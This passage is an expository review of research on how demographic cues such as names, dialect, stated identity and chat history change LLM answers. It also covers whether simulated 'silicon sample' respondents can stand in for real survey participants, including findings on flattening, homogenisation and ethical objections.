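T controls how far the answers spread out, and β tilts the distribution to restore the original average. T was chosen for each question using only the other questions, and the resulting spread was much closer to that of people's answers.

This is good evidence that values are a better cue than group labels for predicting a country's average answers, but the test was fairly easy. The 35 test questions include the importance of religion, whether divorce is justifiable, and whether the person has joined a boycott, which are close to the map's items on God, abortion and petitions. Someone's answers to the map's items would help predict their answers to these test questions without any knowledge of Ghana. The method also needs an existing survey of the country, so it can extend that data to new questions but can't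 replace the interviews.

Yao and colleagues estimated how people's values are distributed in each of four countries, and measured how close models came with no persona, with a cultural one and with a demographic one. Both kinds of persona brought the models closer, but not as close as a random subset of the participants was. Even with demographic details in the prompt, the simulated people resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

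The demographic details should have helped, because differences between demographic groups within a culture were nearly as large as differences between cultures (0.306 and 0.354 on the same measure). The models seem to have lacked accurate information about those groups, which a longer description can't provide.

### From a group's average to one person's answer

Even an accurate description of a group may reveal little about its members, as with nationality and work values. Suppose a country has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 60 per cent of the older group and 40 per cent of the younger group agree with a statement. A pollster would call this a clear generational divide, but guessing "agree" for every older person and "disagree" for every younger one would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Treating a pattern among groups as a fact about individuals is called the ecological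 fallacy.

The two goals require different behaviour from the model. To be right about as many individuals as possible, it should give the majority answer for every older persona, but the simulated poll would then show 100 per cent agreement among older people. To reproduce the poll, it should agree at random 60 per cent of the time, which would make it right about only 52 per cent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A good score on one task is therefore not evidence of success at the other, and Abels and colleagues claim only the population-level result for their method.

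*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) gives the same warning about individuals. It tested demographic prompts on seven datasets and found that they could improve predictions, but that whether they did depended strongly on the wording and the model. Occhipinti and colleagues cite later work in which a person's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgments better than demographic labels did.

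In a study by Yao and colleagues, the values people stated on a questionnaire were a poor guide to their priorities in concrete situations, partly because those priorities depended on the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but on personal life choices they gave independence about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Describing a persona as generally "traditional" would not capture this difference.

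A profile adds information when the group's answers to a question differ from other people's, its members mostly agree with each other, and the model has learned both facts. On the duty to care for parents, respondents to the World Values Survey were nearly unanimous in China but divided in South Korea. The label "Chinese" therefore predicts one person's answer to that question very well and "Korean" predicts it poorly, although either could help a model estimate a national average. To check whether a model has this knowledge, an evaluator can give it questions that real members of the group have answered and compare its error when it is given the profile, no profile or a placebo.

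The profile also has to add information that isn't in the rest of the prompt. If Min-ji has already explained that she is an only child, that her mother can no longer live alone and that she would regret leaving her job, stating that she is Korean may add very little.

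## Testing whether different cues to the same group agree

To test how a model treats Korean users, an evaluator could name the user Min-ji, write in Korean, or have the user say she is from Korea. Most studies choose one of these cues and report the result as a finding about Koreans. That assumes the model would respond the same way to any cue that the user is Korean.

Psychologists usually check this kind of assumption by testing for convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. For example, a questionnaire, an interview and a friend's report that all measure shyness should rank people in roughly the same order. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out the idea in 1959, also required that measures of different things agree less. A shyness questionnaire that correlated with intelligence as strongly as with the interviews would be a poor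 measure of shyness. By the same reasoning, a Korean name and a stated Korean nationality should change a model's answers in similar ways, while a Mexican name should change them differently.

### Four kinds of cue and 14.8 million prompts

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, made both comparisons for Black and White users, and for men and women, in the United States. They began with 501 questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. By varying the wording, jobs and places, they expanded these to 14,440 questions. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender, and the models had to reply with yes, no or a salary in dollars. The researchers used four kinds of cue:

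- Name: a line of stored memory gives the user's first name, from one of three published lists.
- Stated identity: a similar line describes the user, for instance as a Black male.
- Conversation history: an earlier chat comes before the question. The chats come from two datasets of real conversations with people whose race and gender are on record.
- Dialect: the question itself is in African American Vernacular English, which many Black Americans speak, though not all. "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss".

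The combinations came to 14.8 million prompts, which the researchers gave to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

Two cues can have the same average effect and still affect different questions. Tonneau and colleagues therefore calculated a shift for every question, which is the model's average answer with the cue minus its average answer without one. They then correlated the shifts that two cues produced. In this invented example, the shifts are changes in the percentage of yes answers:

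| Should I see a doctor about… | Shift with a name | Shift with dialect |
|---|---|---|
| weight loss? | +10 | 0 |
| tremors? | 0 | +10 |
| bruising? | +10 | +10 |
| headaches? | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +5 | +5 |

The averages are identical but the correlation is zero, so knowing how the name changed an answer is no help in predicting how the dialect changed it. The real correlations, for cues to the same racial group, were as follows:

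| Cues compared | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| One list of names with another | 0.99 |
| One set of conversation histories with the other | 0.92 |
| Names with stated identity | 0.84 |
| Conversation history with other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect with other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the single-cue assumption. The shifts correlated at 0.98 when the same kind of cue pointed to different racial groups, but at only 0.66 when different kinds of cue pointed to the same group. If the models were responding mainly to race, the second correlation would be higher. Replacing the name Tyrone with Greg barely changed the pattern of answers, but using a question in dialect instead of the name Tyrone changed it a great deal.

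The correlation between Black and White users was 0.99 for names alone, as high as the correlation between lists, so the agreement between lists is weak evidence that they measure a response to race. Much of the shift may come from adding any name at all, like the effect of a placebo in persona prompting. Stated identity separated the groups best, but the correlation between them was still 0.89.

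The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 answered each question once and the open models answered three times, so this baseline is imprecise. A model that would say yes 70 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving three yeses in a row. The researchers subtracted the same baseline from the answers under every cue, so its errors appear in all the shifts and make them look more alike than they are. Each dialect shift also depends on a single version of the question, while each name shift averages over dozens of names, and the extra noise lowers the correlations for dialect. Unequal amounts of data may explain part of the gap between 0.98 and 0.66, but they don't explain all the differences between cues. When Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on a sample of prompts, its average answers varied 5 to 18 times as much between cues as between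 runs.

### When the cue decides who seems to be favoured

An auditor usually wants to know which group gets the better answer, but the result can depend on the cue used. Tonneau and colleagues compared average answers for Black and White users in nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, the answers favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. For example, OLMo's average salary recommendation for Black users ranged from 8 per cent below the figure for White users to 0.6 per cent above it, depending on the cue. Cues to gender also gave opposite results in eight of the nine combinations.

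The researchers also counted how often an individual cue disagreed with the direction that most cues supported in each combination. This happened in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, however. Each of the three name lists counted separately towards the majority, which helps to explain why names rarely disagreed with it.

### Why dialect stands apart

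The researchers asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Dialect led Llama to guess Black in 14.5 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9.7 per cent. Names led to that guess in 5 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the list and the model, and conversation history led to it in less than 2 per cent.

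OLMo never identified a speaker as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in OLMo than in either of the other models. Unlike the other cues, dialect changes the wording of the question itself, and that wording can evidently change an answer even if the model, when asked, doesn't identify the speaker as Black. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since a native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected only two. But the comparison was with standard English, which isn't specifically White, so the contrast is less balanced than the one between two sets of names.

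*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) recounts an earlier finding by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues that models gave comparatively positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt named the group, but negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. A study that relied on stated race alone would have missed the negative judgments.

Haq and Saldías compared stating a user's identity with writing in a dialect, using Black, Singaporean and White identities and more than 24,000 responses from two open models. Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals and to answers less like a reference text, while African American dialect had the opposite effects. But the dialect version began with "Yo" and was much more casual than the standard one, so the models may have been reacting to informality.

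*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses text originally written in the dialect because synthetic versions lose some of its features. An evaluator who translates standard English questions into dialect may therefore be testing a version that few speakers would write. All six models in the study favored standard English when continuing the original text.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured models' attitudes to an urban variety of Dutch through word associations and direct ratings. When the association test didn't mention the language varieties or ethnic groups, the two measures correlated at 0.58. Models with stronger stereotypes on one measure thus tended to have stronger stereotypes on the other, but neither measure could replace the other.

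### How cues can correlate well and still disagree about bias

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) report much higher correlations, between 0.91 and 0.96, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models 1,666 questions and writing tasks and collected 10.5 million responses. They used six cues to signal gender, age, and race or ethnicity. Four were a name or a stated identity, each placed in either the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or the user's message. The other two were conversation histories, one type written by people and the other by models.

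The high correlations are compatible with the findings of Tonneau and colleagues because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated shifts from a baseline. Suppose a model recommends $40,000 for a receptionist, $90,000 for an engineer and $250,000 for a surgeon. If one cue adds $3,000 to each figure for women and another subtracts $3,000, the women's salaries under the two cues still correlate perfectly, because the differences between jobs stay the same. Yet the model appears to favour women under one cue and men under the other. Subtracting the baseline removes the differences between jobs and leaves only the effect of the cue.

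The conclusions about bias did vary in the study by Weeber and colleagues. They tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation history written by people | 9 of 24 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

A gap that is significant under one cue and not under another doesn't prove that the two gaps differ, since one may be just above the threshold and the other just below. That could explain a few of these disagreements, but it can hardly explain a range from 1 to 20. Human conversation histories produced significant differences in nine cases, and another cue produced exactly the same set of differences in only two of them.

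Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stated identity as a request for a tailored answer, which is sometimes reasonable. If Min-ji writes "I'm Korean. Should I move home to care for my mother?", she has presumably mentioned her nationality for a reason, whereas signing her name doesn't suggest that she wants a tailored answer. So when the two cues produce different answers, the model isn't always at fault, but a test can't substitute one cue for the other.

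### What else a cue brings with it

Conversation histories are among the most realistic cues, but they contain much more than identity. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed 250 questions about benefits, medicine, law, politics and salaries after more than 34,000 real conversations with chatbots. They tested whether three models' answers depended more on who the user was or on features of the conversation, including its topic, emotions and reading level.

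Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about job searches led to lower ones. For one of the datasets, the researchers also calculated the average difference between the salaries that Gemma, one of the models, recommended to two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
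| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $184 to the difference in recommended salary, while changing the group added $3 to $14. Across the study, significant salary gaps between the most distinct groups averaged about $360, although individual conversations could change a recommendation by up to $20,000.

The models didn't seem to be inferring the users' characteristics. The researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven of these characteristics from the conversations. Only its answers for gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common answer.

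Conversation topic can still produce differences between age groups, even if the model never inferred the user's age. Younger people discussed job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic characteristics fell by about 14 per cent, so topic accounts for only part of that influence. Some links between topic and recommendation have no obvious explanation, such as a doctor being recommended more often after a conversation about pets.

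Register, meaning the level of formality and complexity, also varies with the cue. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, adding a conversation history raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject. Names suggest social class, and so does writing style, because people of different classes tend to differ in how politely and concretely they write to chatbots.

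Whether to remove these influences depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If a service recommends lower salaries to young people because of the topics they usually discuss, an auditor of the service should count that as a real difference in treatment, but a researcher studying what a model associates with young people should hold the topic constant.

The cues may also work differently inside the model. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied how three open models processed clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only mentioned a language or country. For Black patients, notes that stated race activated features linked to words such as "African", while the indirect notes activated features linked to words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean". This is evidence against a single internal response to the group, though some of the difference is unsurprising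 because the indirect notes mentioned countries and languages.

### What is missing for nationality and religion

The two large comparisons of cues used English prompts and covered gender, age, and race or ethnicity in American terms. They didn't test whether different cues to Korean nationality agree with each other, or whether different cues to Islam do. Smaller studies suggest that these cues may not agree either.

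In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested models on questions from users from ten countries, such as what the temperature was in a picture. The users' earlier messages contained hints about their country, such as a local shop or a phone number in the national format. The best models of each family identified the country about 80 per cent of the time after one hint and almost always after two. They were much less reliable at answering in the units used there. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. A model can therefore recognise a group without acting on it, so an evaluator can't validate a cue just by asking the model to guess the user's country. Units are also simpler than values, since people in France all use Celsius but disagree about what they owe their parents.

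Jeripity Venkata measured values in advice, stating the user's country in both English and local-language prompts. Using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points on the five-point scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Averaging the models would have hidden these small effects almost completely.

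A cue also has to distinguish groups that differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* includes Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people answered the same survey in Arabic. None of four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) compares stated identities, such as a person's religion, with descriptions of what people do or look like. In one example, Llama declined to answer a question when the prompt used the word "Muslim" or the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the prompt described a person who prays five times a day. Across religion and five other characteristics, including caste and age, eight open models had an average bias score of 0.05 with stated identities and 0.31 with descriptions, where 0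 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotyped. For religion alone, the score with descriptions was 0.11.

Vedula and colleagues checked that neutral details, such as owning a blue pen, rarely prompted a guess. But a reader may assume that praying five times a day is relevant to the question, and would not assume that about owning a pen. The study also tested stereotypes, not whether a model gives Muslim users different advice.

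To make a claim about how a model responds to Muslims, an evaluator would have to show that several cues Muslims use shift its answers in similar ways, and that cues to other religions don't. Names are especially difficult because an Arabic name suggests ethnicity and language as well as religion. Including Arab Christians and Indonesian Muslims would help separate religion from the other two. Agreement among the cues would not show that the model's answers are accurate, because every cue might trigger the same stereotype. To check accuracy, the evaluator would also need answers from a reference population.

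### A test plan with several cues

For Min-ji's question about moving home, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose at least three kinds of cue that Korean users really give chatbots, such as a name, the Korean language, a stated nationality and an earlier conversation. Prepare many versions of each.
2. Have Koreans check the cues. Vedula and colleagues asked people which group each of 140 candidate cues suggested, and kept only the 60 on which they largely agreed.
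3. Prepare matching cues for a comparison group, such as Japanese users.
4. Add a neutral version of each cue, such as an irrelevant line of memory, an unrelated conversation or a paraphrase. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026), paraphrases with no identity information changed recommendation lists by 0.45 to 0.61 on the study's measure, and identity cues added only 0.03 to 0.08 to that.
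5. Ask the question without a cue many times, and use a separate batch of those answers as the baseline for each cue, so that one unlucky baseline can't make the cues look alike.
6. Combine cues, including ones that conflict, as *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) recommends.
7. Ask the model separately what background it infers, and record the topic, length and reading level of each prompt.

What the evaluator can then claim depends on the pattern of results:

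| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Korean cues shift the answers alike, and Japanese and neutral cues don't | The model responds to Korean identity on these questions |
| Korean, Japanese and neutral cues all shift the answers alike | The model responds to added personal information |
| Only one Korean cue shifts the answers | The model responds to that cue |
| Korean cues shift the answers in opposite directions | The model has no single response to Koreans on these questions |
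| No cue has a detectable effect | Any effect is smaller than the test could detect |

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested stated identities and names in medical cases. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale of pain severity. For decisions about opioids, however, their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they reported detecting no difference but did not claim that none existed.

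When cues conflict, Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them, rather than a pooled figure. Suppose a model recommends moving home 1 percentage point more often when the user has a Korean name, 10 points more often when she writes in Korean, and 25 points more often when she gives her nationality as Korean. The average, 12 points, overstates the effect for a user who only signs her name and understates it for one who gives her nationality.

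## Whether a model should speak for a group of people

Suppose a researcher finds that several cues to Korean identity shift a model's answers in the same way, and that the answers match a survey of Koreans. The next time she needs Korean opinions, she could skip the survey and have the model simulate respondents one at a time from short descriptions. A set of these simulated respondents is called a silicon sample, and several companies already sell them. Some critics object that simulated answers distort the groups they are meant to represent, and some would object even if the answers were accurate.

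### The case for simulated respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the method its name. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, they wrote a first-person backstory from details such as race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for…", and they counted the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability as that person's vote.

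| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote in the survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican vote according to GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Votes that matched, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Votes that matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes that matched, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's six-point error for 2020 would be large for a poll, although its training data ended before that election. Much of its success in matching individual votes came from the backstories, which included party and ideology. Anyone who knows that a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote without a language model. For independents, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. They claim that GPT-3 matches groups, not individuals.

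In another of their tests, GPT-3 listed four words that a person with a given backstory might use to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers attributed 61.7 per cent of the lists written by people to a human, and 61.2 per cent of those written by GPT-3.

The GPT-3 side of that test cost $29. Argyle and colleagues suggest using silicon samples to try out question wordings and decide what to measure before paying for interviews. They also envisage using models "in the absence of human data", which is much riskier because nobody would find out if the model was wrong.

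*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that explored replacing human participants with models. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a reason, eight cited lower costs, eight cited more diverse data, and six cited protecting participants from harm.

Using a model to simulate respondents is most attractive for small or scattered groups, which are hard to survey. It may also be least reliable for these groups, because they have often written little of the text that models learn from. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested personas for groups in Bangladesh defined by religion, gender and politics, and all the models did significantly worse than human respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's simulated samples of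 an understudied national population diverged meaningfully from human ones.

### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

A simulated answer can misportray a group by resembling what outsiders imagine its members would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested for this with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The study also instructed four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and a Llama variant) to answer the same questions and "speak from the perspective of" someone with that identity.

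The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on meaning, which gave 24 comparisons per identity across the four models. For the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

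On two political questions per identity, the models were closer to outsiders than to members of the group in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view of immigration, it focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. A sighted person might assume that blindness affects every opinion in this way.

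The six measures overlap, so the 18 results out of 24 are not independent evidence. The results also show whether a model was closer to members or outsiders, but not by how much, and the two groups gave similar answers for many identities. Yao and colleagues provide some support for the direction of the finding. Their simulated members of Asian cultures matched people's beliefs about their community better than they matched people's own values.

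Wang and colleagues found flattening more consistently, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described how hard it is when other people ignore one's pronouns. The human participants also described disagreements over who counts as non-binary, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

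### Why models misportray and flatten

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a web page mentions "a blind person", the author may well be sighted, so a model trained on such pages partly learns what sighted people think of blind people. This would also explain the result for White people. They seldom mention their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, so much of the text that does mention whiteness may come from other people.

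Their explanation of flattening is weaker. They argue that the standard training objective rewards a model for the likeliest text and so discourages a range of answers. But that objective, called cross-entropy, gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 70 per cent of writers continue a sentence with A and 30 per cent with B, and a model gives A a probability of p, then

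average penalty = −[0.7 × ln(p) + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 1.39 when p is 0.99, so a model that ignores the minority does worse.

Later training is a more likely cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported a 70/30 split when asked for the percentages. When asked for one answer at a time, the same model gave the majority answer in all 200 attempts. It had the information but did not use it when answering as individuals. A researcher who only wants a group's percentages may therefore do better to ask for them directly. This fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that forecasting came closer to survey answers than persona prompting did.

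Wang and colleagues tested a partial remedy for each fault. They tried to reduce misportrayal by replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought answers closer to those of Black people, but helped less for White men and women. The study used only two names per group, although Lutz and colleagues later found a similar benefit from names in a larger comparison of prompts. A more basic limit is that names don't indicate that someone has impaired vision or is non-binary, and these were among the identities that models misportrayed most.

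Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, did not eliminate flattening. At a temperature of 1.4, compared with the usual 1.0, the model began to produce nonsense. Its word choice was by then as varied as people's, but its range of opinions was still narrower.

### Matching the average and losing the spread

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether adult children should provide long-term care for their parents. It surveys people and also runs a simulation, with these invented results:

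| | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average (1 to 5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| Simulated people | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.45 |

The simulation would score perfectly on a test that compares averages. But half of the real people feel strongly and none of the simulated ones do, so the ministry might not expect the conflict that a change in policy would cause.

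Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this loss in 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answered 15 attitude questions as every one of these people, using a profile that included personal values as well as demographic details. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers the profiles could predict. Setting the total variance of people's answers at 1, their figures imply roughly this division:

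| | Differences between profiles | Differences the profile can't predict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is close to the human total, so a check of overall spread could miss how differently that variation is distributed. The simulation shows much less disagreement than real life among people with the same profile, and much more between people with different profiles. Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variation, because repeated runs added only 12 per cent of the variation that profiles fail to predict in people.

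The simulated answers also predicted individuals' answers poorly. They correlated with the answers of the people the models were simulating at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The best statistical prediction from the same profiles reached a correlation of about 0.44.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked at where each simulated person ends up within the group. They gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 of the survey's questions. For each demographic group they found a centre, made up of the median answer to every question, and computed

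homogenisation rate = share of people whose simulated answers are closer to the centre than their own answers are

If another randomly chosen member of the group answered for each person, the share of people pulled towards the centre would be about 50 per cent. It was 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for the largest Qwen model. Profiles improved the match with people's own answers for five of the seven models, but GPT-5.1's average correlation rose only from 0.584 to 0.613. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model pulled more people towards the centre.

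A high rate isn't always a mistake, because the group's typical answer may be the best guess about a member. But a sample made up of such guesses has too little variety. The best-guess explanation doesn't fit one smaller Qwen model, because adding the profile made its answers less accurate while still moving them towards the centre for 69.4 per cent of people.

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4 per cent. They interpret this as a partial recovery of individuality, but the model's answers evidently moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the individual's. Their correlation with people's own answers fell to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, both lower than when the model had no information about the person.

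Developers sometimes train a model on survey answers to improve its cultural alignment. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small open models, using answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. Alignment rose in every model, but the average number of different options each model chose per question fell from more than 2 to between 1.1 and 1.7. The average among people was 3.6.

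Zhang and colleagues also scored how much personas from different countries disagreed. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the extra training and below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for people. These scores complement the studies of variety within a group.

One question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Among the human respondents, 53.8 per cent said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the retrained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this answer was a safe compromise because it is close to several common ones. "Trust somewhat" would have been safer, because repeating an option that more than half of people choose always gives the smallest average error. The training set was small, so a larger one might do less damage.

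A simulation can match the distribution of a population's answers to each question and still produce unrealistic people. Suppose half of a population thinks that children owe their parents care and that the eldest should provide it, while the other half rejects both ideas. A simulation could get 50 per cent agreement on each question by drawing the two answers separately, but half of its simulated people would then accept one idea and reject the other, which nobody in the real population does.

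Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test for this by treating each person's 100 answers as a point and measuring how far real people are from the nearest simulated one:

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the ratio reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst. A second sample of real people would score about 1. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the human percentages scored 1.16. The program had an unfair advantage because its percentages came from the same people it was meant to match. But it ignored correlations between answers, and the models still covered people less well. More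 capable models such as GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap in some settings, but none did as well as a statistical model that also used those correlations.

### Measuring agreement within a group

Anthropologists have a method for estimating how far a group shares one set of answers. Cultural consensus theory, from the 1980s, was designed for questions to which the researcher doesn't know the accepted answer. It works in four steps:

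1. Correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's.
2. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. The share it accounts for shows how strong the consensus is.
3. Give each respondent a "competence" score according to how closely they follow the pattern.
4. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher scores.

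If two people with a competence of 1 choose option 2, and one with a competence of 0.5 chooses option 4, the consensus answer is (2 + 2 + 0.5 × 4) / 2.5 = 2.4, which rounds to option 2. "Competence" here means agreement with the prevailing view, so a dissenter who understands the culture perfectly would score low.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to ten models that answered for the same countries. They compared the consensus answers of people and models, and the strength of consensus in each. The table shows four of their twelve subjects, with five ethnically diverse countries before the slash and five less diverse ones after it:

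| Subject | Questions with the same consensus answer | Strength of consensus, models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with each other more than people do. This would count as a success under an ordinary alignment score. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other on answers that mostly weren't the human consensus. On happiness, they agreed less than people did, especially in the less diverse countries, so models don't always exaggerate consensus.

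One weakness of the comparison is that each country's simulated group consisted of ten models answering six versions of a prompt, rather than sixty imagined citizens. The group's variety therefore comes from differences between models and wordings. Half of the models were versions of Qwen, which may account for some of their agreement. The method would be more informative if one model played many personas, and Pothugunta and Lalor say that even then it should not replace asking people.

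### Objections that better accuracy would not remove

Wang and colleagues would still worry about speaking for others even if a future model reproduced a group's answers perfectly, including the disagreements. Carers and relatives of autistic people, for example, have often pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma. A perfect model would correctly represent what autistic people want, but someone else would still decide when to consult it, what to ask and whether to act on the answer.

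Agnew and colleagues object that replacing human participants with simulated ones takes power away from people. They distinguish representation, which means responding to people's interests, from inclusion, which means giving people influence over the outcome. A simulated participant cannot refuse to answer, withdraw its data, complain about the project or report it to a regulator, as a human can. An organisation that "consults" one therefore appears to allow participation while keeping all the control. They find it ironic that some have proposed simulating marginalised groups to remedy their exclusion.

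How much this matters depends on what the participation was for. People who answer an ordinary opinion poll don't choose the questions or control the results, so replacing them takes away little influence, though it does take away their chance to refuse. But if a city redesigning its buses simulates disabled residents instead of inviting them, it defeats the main purpose of the consultation. Agnew and colleagues would add that researchers should also share more power with survey respondents, but that criticism applies to existing surveys as much as to silicon samples.

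Agnew and colleagues also argue that simulation undermines understanding. A researcher who watches someone rate a website can interpret the rating because she can imagine being in that person's place. If an alien nudged the mouse and the computer recorded the same rating, she would have no reason to think it expressed a preference. Models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can imagine being in a model's place. This objection is strong against using a model to explain why people hold an opinion, but weaker against using one to predict how many hold it, since forecasters already do that with equations, which requires no such understanding.

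A third objection is that identity prompts essentialise people, treating a social category as fixed and as determining how its members think. When GPT-4 played a Black woman replying to a friend's post, its responses included "Hey girl!", while it wrote "Hey buddy" when playing White men. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, recommends fuller descriptions, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. Lin admits that the person writing the prompt still decides which parts of an identity matter.

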